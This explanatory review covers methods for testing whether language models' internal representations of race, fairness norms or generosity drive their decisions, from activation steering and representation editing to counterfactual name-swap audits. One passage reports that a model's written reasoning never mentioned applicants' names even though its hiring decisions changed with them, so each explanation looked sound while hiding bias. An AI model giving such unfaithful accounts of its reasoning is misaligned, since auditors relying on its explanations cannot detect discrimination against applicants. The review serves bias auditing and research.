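# Testing whether a model's internal representation of fairness changes its decisions: activation steering, representation editing and counterfactual prompts

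## What a fairness representation is, and what it means for it to drive decisions

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. People now use or test such models for decisions about other people, such as whether to grant a loan, whom to admit to a college, or how to read a medical case. Auditors usually check for bias by submitting applications that differ only in the applicant's race or gender and comparing the answers. A newer line of research studies the numbers that the model computes between receiving the application and giving its answer. Some patterns in those numbers, called representations, track an applicant's race, while others track the principle of equal treatment or a leaning towards even splits of money. Finding a representation doesn't show that it affects the decision, so researchers change it, or the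 words in the prompt that give rise to it, and check whether the decisions change as predicted.

### From an application to a decision

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) of the Bank of England traced how a model processes mortgage applications. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications. Both applications in a pair give the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one has a typically White American name and the other a typically Black one. Their main model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion parameters.

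The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through 48 layers of computation. At each layer, every token has its own list of several thousand numbers, called an activation. Each layer computes an update from the current activation and adds it to that activation, and the running total is called the residual stream. The update can also use information from earlier tokens, so the activation at the last token of the prompt holds information about the name, the credit score and the rest of the application.

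The model uses that last activation to compute a score for every token it might write next. Tripathy and Buckmann allowed only two answers, "A" for approve and "B" for deny, so the decision is the one with the higher score. The gap between the scores, M = score(A) − score(B), also determines the probability of approval, 1 / (1 + e^(−M)). This probability is 0.5 when M is 0 and about 0.88 when M is 2.

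"Policy" here means the model's mapping from inputs to the probabilities of its possible answers. An intervention that lowers an applicant's chance of approval from 90% to 60% changes the policy, even though "approve" is still the more likely answer.

An activation with thousands of numbers is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is a vector in that space along which some concept seems to vary. To find a direction for race, Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the activation for each White-name application from the activation for its Black-name twin and averaged the differences. The length of this average difference grows from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then drops to about 8 in the last. Even at its peak, it is only about 1% of the size of the activations. The model's decisions barely differed by race: it approved 27.27% of the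 White-name applications and 27.13% of the Black-name ones. The two applications in a pair got different decisions in 22 of 1,500 cases, with 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name. These results are consistent with the race signal being unused, but also with later layers suppressing its effect.

### Three different things called a fairness representation

The race signal in Gemma represents a protected attribute, a trait that should not affect the decision. It does not represent fairness. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) define the matching test as a requirement of invariance, meaning that a credit-scoring model's predictions should stay the same when an auditor shifts its internal gender signal. For other concepts the requirement is dependence. For example, an admissions model should respond to an applicant's schooling. If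 loan approvals change when the signal for a protected attribute changes but the applicants' finances do not, that is evidence that the attribute drives decisions, which is undesirable.

A signal for fairness as a norm instead represents a rule, such as "treat everyone alike" or "a relevant difference between groups can justify different treatment". In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether anyone should make an effort to raise the representation of Black Americans, of White Americans or of neither group in a given occupation. In their benchmark, the correct answer is "Black Americans" for postsecondary teachers, among whom Black Americans are heavily underrepresented, and "neither" for sewing machine operators. The team added a label for one principle or the other to the prompt and recorded which neurons, the individual units inside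 a layer, responded most. Switching off the top 100 in each layer reduced correct equal-treatment answers by 34.89% on average and correct group-difference answers by 17.11%, far more than switching off random neurons did.

For a norm, the good and bad results are reversed, because the worrying case is a norm that has no effect on decisions. The experiment selected neurons that responded to a label in the prompt, so it shows only that models use a principle when the prompt names it. For prompts without a label, the team reports only correlational evidence. The equal-treatment neurons were the more active group in over 70% of scenarios in six of seven models.

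The remaining meaning of fairness is a preference about how goods are shared. The standard test is the dictator game, in which a player receives 100 units of money and chooses how much to give to an anonymous stranger. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026; a different Zhang and a different Wang) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, play the game. The model gave away 46.4% by default, 49.1% when told to be generous and 22.1% when told to be selfish. If an internal preference drives these choices, strengthening or weakening it should change how much the model gives, even when the prompt stays the same.

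*IDEEA* (2026), a paper on steering methods, distinguishes four preferences in the dictator game: maximising one's lead over the other player, minimising the gap between the two, maximising one's own payoff and maximising the total. In the plain game, where every unit given is a unit received, players' choices don't distinguish all four. A competitive player and a self-interested player both give nothing, and a player who cares only about the total is indifferent. If each unit instead quadruples on its way to the recipient, the equality-minded player gives 20, which leaves both with 80, and the player who maximises the total gives all 100. The plain game alone therefore can't show whether a signal that moves gifts towards 50 stands for generosity or for equality.

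These meanings are easy to confuse. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) extracted a direction from pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped statements about race. Subtracting it also stopped the model from making biased assumptions about gender and occupation, so the direction doesn't represent race alone. The team interprets it as a general representation of bias, which is closer to a norm than to a protected attribute.

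### What "drives" means

Here, a representation drives decisions if changing it, with the prompt and the model's parameters fixed, changes the decision probabilities as the hypothesis predicts, and an equally large but unrelated change does not. Zou and colleagues grade the evidence by the type of experiment. Reading the concept from the activations gives a correlation. Strengthening or weakening the signal and observing the output tests for a causal effect. Removing the signal tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Removing it and then putting it back tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour.

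The grades can conflict. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) studies how language models slant advice towards their own opinions. Pushing activations along a direction for agreement or disagreement changed the models' replies on moral questions, and a push half as large had an intermediate effect. Deleting the same direction left the replies unchanged, which the paper attributes to redundancy, since the model may also hold the same information elsewhere. The deletion test alone would have suggested that the direction had no effect.

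A signal that changes a model's decisions when amplified may still have little effect in ordinary use. Activation steering means adding a multiple λ of a direction to the activations while the model runs. When Tripathy and Buckmann added the race direction to middle layers with λ = 40, nearly all of the 32 White-name applications that the model had approved in their test sample turned into denials. Pushing Black-name denials towards the White-name side flipped few decisions. But λ = 40 is forty times the average gap between the two sets of names, so the experiment shows that later layers would act on a race signal much stronger than the one real names produce. This is relevant evidence on whether the model could come to discriminate under a hostile prompt or after further training. Whether it discriminates now has to be judged by comparing its decisions across names without steering, and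 in this case changing the name made almost no difference.

### Why reading a signal is not enough

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property, such as the applicant's race, from a model's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, because the classifier is a separate program and can rely on anything that correlates with its target. Probing would be easy in the mortgage example because the prompt includes the applicant's name, and activations that encode the name also encode whatever it reveals.

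Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. A probe could identify whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing that information from the model's last layer barely changed word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.00% to 94.21%. Removing fine-grained parts of speech, which a probe could identify with 90% accuracy, cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%. Part of that drop came from the number of directions removed, since deleting the same number of random directions cut accuracy to 56%. Across the six properties studied, how accurately a probe could identify a property did not predict how much removing it reduced word prediction accuracy.

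An intervention gives stronger evidence than observation because the researcher sets the signal instead of observing it alongside everything that goes with it. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that this is easier to do with models than with patients. A researcher can run the same model on the same prompt with and without an edit, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

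Interventions can still mislead. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) reports that recommendations for men and women grew further apart after an attempt to remove the gender direction from models that recommend books and films. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found that an edit to a speech recognition model can change a probe's output with little reliable gain in accuracy for the affected speakers.

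### The linear representation hypothesis

Most of these methods assume that a concept corresponds to a single direction, which is usually called the linear representation hypothesis. In the working version given in *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), each concept has a vector d, and the projection of an activation h onto it, h · d, rises steadily with the presence of the concept. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) split the traditional hypothesis into the claims that every representation lies along a line and that the model's state at any moment is a sum of a few of these representations. Versions differ enough that *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats them as a family of hypotheses.

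The claim about lines is false for some concepts. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, and no rotation splits it into two independent parts, because knowing one coordinate narrows down the other. They intervened on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and showed that the models use the circle for calculations such as counting forward from a given day.

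They also interpreted the circle as continuous, with times of day lying between one day and the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found seven separate states with nothing meaningful between them. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, but mentioning a clock time shifted a weekday's position by at most 6.3 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as much. Steering around the circle at an early layer changed the output in steps.

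Both results are relevant to race and gender. A direction computed from Black and White names captures the contrast between those two groups and may not apply to other groups. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) acknowledge that some notions of gender have several dimensions, but assume one for simplicity. If a concept has more than one dimension, steering along a single direction can fail because the direction is incomplete, so a null result is weak evidence that the concept doesn't matter. Equal changes in λ also don't guarantee equal changes in the concept.

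### Early history

The idea of a bias direction predates today's language models. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In an embedding that Google had trained on news articles, they found that the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" was close to the difference between those for "computer programmer" and "homemaker". They located a gender direction and removed it from words that are gender-neutral by definition, such as "nurse", while keeping it in words such as "father".

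In 2020 Vig and colleagues took the question from word vectors to the internals of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. After "The man said that", the figures were 2.4% and 31.5%. To find which neurons carried this gender bias, the team kept "nurse" in the prompt but set chosen neurons to the values they would have had with "man". Much of the bias ran through relatively few components. Amnesic probing, introduced the same year and published in a journal in 2021, tested whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it from the model's representations and checking whether the predictions change. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used the name "representation engineering" for both reading and controlling concepts inside a model, and applied both to honesty, power-seeking and bias.

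### Who can run these tests

All of this requires access to a model's activations while it runs. Developers have that access to their own systems. Everyone else needs open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and enough computing power to run and edit them. In their study of fairness norms, Zhang and colleagues compared prompts on ten models but switched off neurons in only seven, with 4 to 14 billion parameters each. Of the other three, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 are larger open models that needed more memory for this work than the team's hardware had, and OpenAI has not released the weights of GPT-5.6-Luna.

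Most published results therefore come from models far smaller than the strongest current systems, and there is little reason to assume that they apply to those systems. They do not even hold reliably across small models. When Tripathy and Buckmann repeated their steering experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, which is similar in size to Gemma, the asymmetry reversed, and the Black-name approvals were the easiest to flip.

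## Writing down the expected effect before intervening

The reversal between Gemma and Qwen counts against a hypothesis only if someone predicted for which applicants the model's decision would be easier to change. Adding a large enough vector to a model's activations nearly always changes some output, and concepts like fairness and generosity are so vague that a researcher can explain almost any change afterwards.

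In the ultimatum game, for example, a proposer offers to split a sum of money, and a responder either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) uses the responder's choice to measure altruism, asking 40 simulated players whether they accept offers of 10 to 100 tokens out of 100. If steering leads the players to accept lower offers, that looks altruistic, because accepting leaves the proposer with money, but if they start rejecting low offers, that looks like a sense of fairness. A researcher hoping for "prosocial" behaviour in general could report success either way, so the experiment would not test that expectation.

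A prediction that can fail states which way the decisions should move for positive and negative λ, roughly how far, and in which tasks.

The effect of changing the prompt is a natural guide to how large the steering effect should be. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, gave Gemma 2B Instruct, a small Google model, invented college applications. In one test it admitted 62% of applicants with White names and 49.75% of those with Black names. If λ = 1 shifts the activations by the average difference between the two sets of names, steering from Black towards White should raise admissions by about 12 points. A rise of 2 points would suggest that most of the names' effect depends on something other than this direction, while a rise of 40 would suggest that steering has a much larger effect than real names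 do.

The scope of a prediction matters because small changes in framing can greatly change a model's behaviour. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, how much of a pot of money one player should give another. It recommended about 1% when advising the player, but gave about 46% when playing in the first person. A prediction about the model's generosity is therefore too vague to check unless it specifies the role.

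### Invariance and dependence

In Cyberey and colleagues' six-step audit, the auditor also describes the setting, writes down the requirements and prepares the test cases before extracting any steering vector. Each requirement is that the decisions should either be invariant to the concept or depend on it. To check this, the auditor runs the model at values of λ from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and fits a straight line to the outputs. The slope, S, measures how sensitive the decisions are to the concept.

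- Invariance requires |S| ≤ ε, a slope small enough to ignore.
- Dependence requires |S| ≥ ε, a slope large enough to matter.

The threshold ε also has to be set before intervening, because an auditor who picks it after seeing the slopes can pass or fail any model. If the output is a probability, ε = 0.01 allows a change of up to two percentage points between λ = −1 and λ = 1.

The dependence formula uses the absolute value of the slope, so a model that marked applicants down for better schooling would satisfy it. The auditor should therefore add the expected sign. The invariance formula can be satisfied even when steering changes decisions, because the slope is an average. The slope can be zero when a push towards "female" helps half the applicants and harms the other half, or when approvals rise for pushes in both directions. Reporting the flip rate, the share of decisions that change,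 would reveal both cases.

A requirement describes how a good model would behave, which may differ from what the researcher predicts this model will do. An auditor who suspects gender bias in a credit model would write down invariance to gender as the requirement, but predict that pushing the representation towards "female" will violate it by raising the probability of a "bad credit" rating.

### Different ideas of fairness predict different policies

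If a researcher finds a direction for fairness as a norm and adds it to a model, the expected effect on the model's decisions depends on which idea of fairness the direction represents.

One idea is that equal qualifications should get the same decision. Nguyen and Tan adopt it and measure departures from it with a number they call BiasScore. They take a set of qualifications q, pair it with names that suggest each of four races (Asian, Black, Latino and White), and record each decision D as 1 for acceptance or 0 for rejection. They then compute the standard deviation σ of the four decisions and average it over all N profiles:

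BiasScore = 100 × (1/N) × Σ σ(D(q, Asian), D(q, Black), D(q, Latino), D(q, White))

A profile contributes 0 if all four versions get the same answer, 43.3 if one differs from the other three, and 50 if they split two against two. The score therefore runs from 0 to 50. Gemma 2B scored 13.54 on admissions, so the decision depended on the name for between 27% of profiles (if every disagreement was two against two) and 31% (if every one was three against one).

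Another idea is that groups should have equal acceptance rates. But a model could accept only the Asian and White versions of half the profiles and only the Black and Latino versions of the other half. Every group would then have an acceptance rate of 50%, and the BiasScore would be 50, the worst possible. With real applicants, qualifications may also differ between groups. If 60% of one group and 40% of another meet a grade requirement, applying it identically to everyone gives unequal acceptance rates. Equalising the rates would mean treating some equally qualified people differently, so a "fairness" direction can't be expected to produce both equal rates and equal treatment.

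A low BiasScore alone is also poor evidence of fairness, since a model that rejects everyone scores 0. This happened when Nguyen and Tan told Gemma that they did not support affirmative action and that it should not affect the decision. The acceptance rate fell from about 55% to 0, so the BiasScore fell to 0 as well. They therefore also report Outcome Δ, the change in the average acceptance rate. A prediction for a debiasing experiment should cover both measures, for example that BiasScore halves while the acceptance rate moves by no more than 5 points.

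Decisions about whether to divide money equally involve no qualifications to hold constant, but "fair" is still ambiguous. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how people and models allocate goods. In one of its problems, only one allocation left everyone equally well off. People chose it more often than any other, in 32.6% of answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose it once in 100 answers, and the other models never did. Across the problems, the models tended to favour efficiency over equality. Someone who steers such a model towards "fairness" has to say whether the allocation should become more equal or the total larger.

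### The Fehr–Schmidt model

For games about money, economists have a model that turns a preference for equality into exact predictions. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published it in 1999. A player who receives x while the other player receives y has the utility

U = x − a · max(y − x, 0) − b · max(x − y, 0)

The player likes money but dislikes having either less or more than others. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) calls the weight on being behind "envy" and the weight on being ahead "guilt". Papers use different letters for these weights. Here a is envy, which is at least 0, and b is guilt.

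Take a dictator who has 100 units and gives away g. As long as g is at most 50, the dictator keeps 100 − g and is ahead by 100 − 2g, so

U = (100 − g) − b(100 − 2g) = 100(1 − b) + (2b − 1)g

Until the split is even, each extra unit given changes the dictator's utility by 2b − 1. If b is below 0.5, this is negative and the best gift is 0. If b is above 0.5, it is positive and the best gift is 50, because past an even split the dictator has less than the recipient and each further unit lowers utility by 1 + 2a. With b = 0.3, for instance, keeping everything gives a utility of 70 and an even split gives 50. With b = 0.7, an even split still gives 50, but keeping everything gives only 30.

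So the model predicts that steering that raises b from 0.1 to 0.4 should not change the gift, while a small further increase should move it from 0 to 50. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) treats this jump as a drawback of the linear form because it rules out gifts in between. One remedy, which Cook and colleagues use, is to add a random term to utility. The player then chooses higher-utility options more often but not always, so the average gift can change gradually.

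Now take a responder in the ultimatum game who receives an offer s below 50. Accepting leaves the responder behind by 100 − 2s and is worth s − a(100 − 2s). Rejecting leaves both players with nothing and is worth 0. The responder accepts if

s − a(100 − 2s) ≥ 0, that is, s(1 + 2a) ≥ 100a, or s ≥ 100a / (1 + 2a)

When the envy weight a is 0, any offer is acceptable. The minimum acceptable offer is 25 at a = 0.5 and 33.3 at a = 1, and it approaches but never reaches 50 as a grows. Raising a from 0 to 0.5 adds 25 units, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only about 8, so the expected size of a steering effect depends on the model's envy weight before steering.

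The responder's result does not depend on guilt. Envy has no effect on the dictator's gift, so a study that uses only the dictator game cannot measure the envy parameter, a.

### Telling generosity from aversion to unfair treatment

A generous player cares about the other player's payoff, whoever is ahead. We can represent this by adding c times the other player's payoff to the utility. Accepting an offer s is then worth s − a(100 − 2s) + c(100 − s), and the lowest acceptable offer becomes 100(a − c) / (1 + 2a − c). At a = 0.5, raising c from 0 to 0.2 lowers that minimum from 25 to 16.7. Once c reaches a, the responder accepts even an offer of 0, because rejecting it would only take money from the proposer.

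In the ultimatum game, more generosity should lower a responder's minimum acceptable offer, while more aversion to unfair treatment should raise it. But in the dictator game, several of the candidate preferences lead to similar choices.

| What steering strengthens | Gift as dictator | Minimum acceptable offer as responder |
|---|---|---|
| Generosity (c) | Rises, up to 50 | Falls |
| Guilt about being ahead (b) | Rises, up to 50 | No change |
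| Envy, or aversion to unfair treatment (a) | No change | Rises |
| Aversion to inequality in both directions (a and b) | Rises, up to 50 | Rises |

Zhang and colleagues found that steering towards "generous" raised both gifts and minimum acceptable offers, which fits the last row better than the first.

### What the model has shown about language models

Published estimates can help set a starting point, but they vary widely. Ross and colleagues found in 2024 that the choices of the models they tested generally showed more guilt and less envy than people's choices.

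Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, reported the same pattern for Google's Gemma-7B, with a ≈ 0.454 and b ≈ 0.542. They cite human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for envy and 0.2 to 0.3 for guilt. Their envy estimate is doubtful. By the formula above, a responder with a = 0.454 should reject anything below 23.8% of the pot, yet Gemma accepted any positive offer. The pots held only 2 to 10 units and the offers were whole numbers, so the experiment was unlikely to locate the threshold accurately.

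In January 2026 Cook and colleagues published dictator-game estimates for nine open-weight models. Converted from the logarithms in their table, the guilt weight b is about 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick, which gave little, and between 1.5 and 3.7 for the other eight. The human averages they cite for the two weights are about 0.42 and 0.49. They could not fit a tenth model, Gemma 3, because it gave 0 every time. Values of b above 1 mostly reflect how tightly the gifts cluster around 50. Read literally, they would mean that a player would throw away its own money to stop being ahead, which would be strange. The high values imply that positive steering should do nothing visible, because a model that already splits evenly has no room to give more, and that negative steering has to lower b a long way before the gifts fall.

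Other results don't fit the Fehr–Schmidt model well. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, ran the ultimatum game with different stakes and with human or AI opponents. Gu (2026), in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, extended the experiment to five consumer chatbots and stakes of $10 to $10,000. The chatbots offered 30–47% of the pot. As responders, they demanded a smaller share when the stakes were higher, whereas in the model the minimum share is the same for any pot. They also demanded 11 to 26 percentage points more when acting on behalf of a human. This increase is larger than the effect of doubling a from 0.5 to 1, so a steering experiment has to keep the stakes and the players' identities fixed.

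Estimates from one kind of task may also not predict much about behavior in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared standard preference questionnaires and allocation tasks with three games in which private and common interests conflict. When the prompt included no persona, the questionnaires and allocation tasks suggested more concern for others than the models showed in the games. Estimates from one game helped predict choices in another. A researcher who finds a direction with simple allocation questions should therefore predict its effect in a public goods game separately.

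Abels and colleagues also account for randomness in a model's choices, which can look like a preference. A dictator who picks a number between 0 and 100 at random gives 50 on average. If steering only makes a selfish model's choices more random, its mean gift will rise towards an even split. The prediction should therefore cover the spread of gifts as well as the mean.

### A sample prediction sheet

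Some published work already includes something close to a written sheet of expected effects. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) lists the share of the money that each type of player should claim in the ultimatum game. A greedy proposer should claim at least 70%, a fair one 50% and a selfless one at most 30%. For responders, the figures are at least 60%, 50% and at most 40%. These ranges are rules of thumb drawn from experiments with people. The Fehr–Schmidt model would not produce the range for greedy responders, because a responder in that model never rejects an even split, however envious.

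The sheet below is for the hypothesis that a direction represents generosity. It assumes that unsteered play gave a = 0.5 and b = 0.55, and that λ = 1 adds 0.2 to c while λ = −1 subtracts 0.2. These inputs are invented, and the entries for the two games follow from the formulas above.

| Task | λ = −1 | λ = 0 | λ = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator: units given out of 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Responder: lowest offer accepted | 31.8 | 25 | 16.7 |
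| Arithmetic puzzles with numerical answers | No change | Usual answers | No change |
| Dictator, steered with a random vector of equal length | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The puzzles test whether the vector simply pushes every number up or down. Zhang and colleagues used three questions from a test of cognitive reflection for this purpose. Because real choices are noisy, the researcher would also write down margins, such as a fall of at least 10 units in the average gift at λ = −1, a shift of at least 5 units in the responder's minimum for each sign, and a change of less than 2 units in the random-vector row.

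A responder's minimum that rises at λ = +1 and falls at λ = −1 would refute the hypothesis, even if the gifts change exactly as predicted. If the gifts change but the minimum does not, guilt is the better explanation. If the puzzle answers or the random-vector gifts change as much as the steered gifts do, the experiment supports none of the preferences in the model.

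## Measuring decisions with counterfactual prompts

Counterfactual prompts measure how much a model's decisions depend on a particular feature, which a researcher needs to know before steering the model. They are copies of one prompt that differ only in that feature, such as the applicant's name, so a systematic difference in the decisions must come from the feature or from something the model associates with it.

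### From résumés to prompts

The method comes from labour economics. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers who had advertised jobs in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Half had distinctively White names, such as Emily Walsh, and half had distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha Washington. They assigned the names at random, so the two groups had the same qualifications on average. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names.

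An employer who received the same résumé twice under different names would probably notice, so each employer got up to four different résumés, half with each kind of name. A language model keeps no memory between separate requests, so a researcher can use a matched-pair design, submitting the same application twice with only the name changed and comparing the two decisions.

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, applied the idea to Anthropic's Claude 2.0. They had a language model draft 96 yes-or-no questions about decisions such as loans, visas and job offers, and kept 70 after reviewing them by hand. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gave 9,450 prompts. In a second version, they used a name to convey race and gender. They recorded the probability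 of "yes" as well as the answer, which reveals shifts too small to change a decision. Their measure, the log odds of "yes", is the same as the score gap M in the mortgage example. An increase of 1 raises a probability from 50% to 73%.

Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people of colour over an otherwise identical 60-year-old white man, and disfavoured older applicants. The racial differences were smaller when the prompt indicated race only through a name, and for Black names they were not statistically significant. Adding a sentence saying that discrimination is illegal, or telling the model to ignore demographic details, removed most of the differences, which for a time suggested that a well-worded instruction was enough to prevent discrimination.

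### Counting the pairs that disagree

If the researcher records only "yes" or "no", each pair of applications falls into one of four cells. Here are invented results for 1,000 pairs:

| | Black name: yes | Black name: no |
|---|---|---|
| White name: yes | 560 | 30 |
| White name: no | 60 | 350 |

The model accepted 590 applications with White names and 620 with Black names, a gap of 3 percentage points. The 910 pairs with matching decisions add equally to both totals, so the whole gap comes from the other 90, called discordant pairs. Only the White name got a "yes" in some of these (n_W = 30), and only the Black name did in the rest (n_B = 60). The gap is (n_B − n_W) / 1,000, or 3 points, and the flip rate is (n_W + n_B) / 1,000, or 9%.

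If race made no systematic difference, a discordant pair would be as likely to favour one name as the other, and n_W and n_B would differ only by chance, like heads and tails. McNemar's test measures how far they are from equal:

χ² = (|n_W − n_B| − 1)² / (n_W + n_B)

For the table, χ² is 29² / 90, or about 9.3. Chance produces a value above 3.84 5% of the time, and one above 9.3 about 0.2% of the time. If 500 pairs had disagreed instead, with 235 favouring the White name and 265 the Black name, the gap would still be 3 points, but χ² would be only 1.7, which chance would exceed about one time in five. The 22 discordant mortgage pairs that Tripathy and Buckmann found, split 12 to 10, give a χ² of 0.05.

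The gap and the flip rate can rank models differently. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications for real job postings. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-120b favoured the White name in 1,382 pairs and the Black name in 1,421. The gap of 0.16 percentage points (χ² = 0.5) shows no sign of a consistent racial preference, but changing the name reversed the decision in almost 12% of pairs. Google's Gemma-4-31B flipped in only 2.3% of pairs, but 354 of those flips favoured the Black name and 193 the White name (χ² = 47). A high flip rate with no clear direction may mean that any new name disturbs the model's borderline decisions. Swapping two names from the same racial group would test this.

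McNemar's test also assumes independent pairs. Gao and colleagues drew four pairs from each job posting, so they repeated the analysis with whole postings as the unit and reached the same conclusions. Only one of their models, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names, by 2.12 points. Of the 13 later models, seven favoured Black names even after a correction for the number of models tested, and none significantly favoured White names.

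### When the prompt looks more like real hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether instructions against bias still work when a prompt contains the kind of detail an employer would include. They used three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open-weight models (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B and Gemma-3 27B). Some tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet. Each model read real résumés of IT workers, with names and pronouns that signalled race and gender, and decided whether to interview the applicant.

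Every prompt included one of four instructions:

- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal;
- an emphatic warning, taken from Tamkin and colleagues, against favouring or disfavouring any group;
- advice to look for hidden assumptions and for requirements that the job does not really need;
- a long statement about equal opportunity, which warned that a language model might favour one group even with good intentions.

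With little else in the prompt, the average racial gap was 2 points or less for every model. The gender gap was usually small too, although GPT-4o favoured women by almost 4 points. Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's public careers page. The racial gap rose to between 7 and 9 points in the commercial models. In the open-weight models it ranged from 2 points for Gemma-2 to 12 for Mistral. These figures are averages over the four instructions. When the instruction was the advice about hidden assumptions, Mistral's gap was 15 points.

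The gaps in these realistic prompts favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. They remained about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted the language about diversity from Meta's page, which suggests that this language was not the main cause. Every run of these prompts included an instruction against bias, so we can't tell whether the instructions contributed to the gaps.

Other changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. When the commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the racial gap under the Meta description shrank to 0 to 4 points. It rose back to 5 to 8 points when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The open-weight models showed gaps of about 2.5 to 6 points when the prompt combined a strict selection rule with a description of General Motors.

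Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They then examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained to reason at length, changed its decision when the applicant's name and pronouns changed. Its reasoning never mentioned the name or pronouns. One résumé showed a career in government and military IT. The model described the skills as transferable and recommended an interview when the applicant was Tamika Williams, but counted the same background against Todd Baker and rejected him. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own, so an auditor who reads the reasoning one application at a time would miss the bias.

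Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. In another test, Karvonen and Marks deleted the names and added a line about membership of a college's alumni technology network, using either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). All four open-weight models favoured the historically Black colleges, by 2 to 3 points in Gemma-2 27B and Gemma-3 27B and by nearly 8 in Gemma-3 12B and Mistral.

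### Moving race and gender to a neutral midpoint

Karvonen and Marks next edited the activations of the four open-weight models. They computed directions for race and gender from Tamkin and colleagues' invented scenarios, not from the résumés. While a model read an application, they set the part of each activation along these directions to the midpoint between the two groups' averages, at every layer and token. A later section gives the formula. The table shows the results for prompts with the Meta description, averaged over the four instructions. A positive gap favours Black names. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

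| Model | Racial gap, before → after (points) | Acceptance rate, before → after | MMLU score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 39.7% → 32.9% | 79.92% → 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 79.6% → 79.3% | 75.67% → 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.9 → 0.5 | 83.1% → 86.7% | 77.29% → 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 53.5% → 67.0% | 73.19% → 69.48% |

Across all the tests, the remaining bias was typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. These figures are averages over the four instructions, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. For Gemma-3 12B, the average racial gap was 0.2 points, but the gaps for individual instructions ranged from 1.8 points in favour of Black names to 2.7 in favour of White names. With one instruction, the model still favoured women by 5.4 points. The samples were also small, with about 220 applications per racial group for each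 instruction, so a single changed decision moves the racial gap by almost half a point.

The loss of general knowledge was negligible for Mistral and Gemma-2 and clearest for Gemma-3 12B, which lost 3.7 points on MMLU. Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of applicants with White names and 59% of those with Black names. After it, both rates rose to about 67%. If the edit had only made race neutral, we would expect both rates to end up between 48% and 59%, so it must have changed something else that affects the decision. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but that doesn't explain why both rates rose above 59%.

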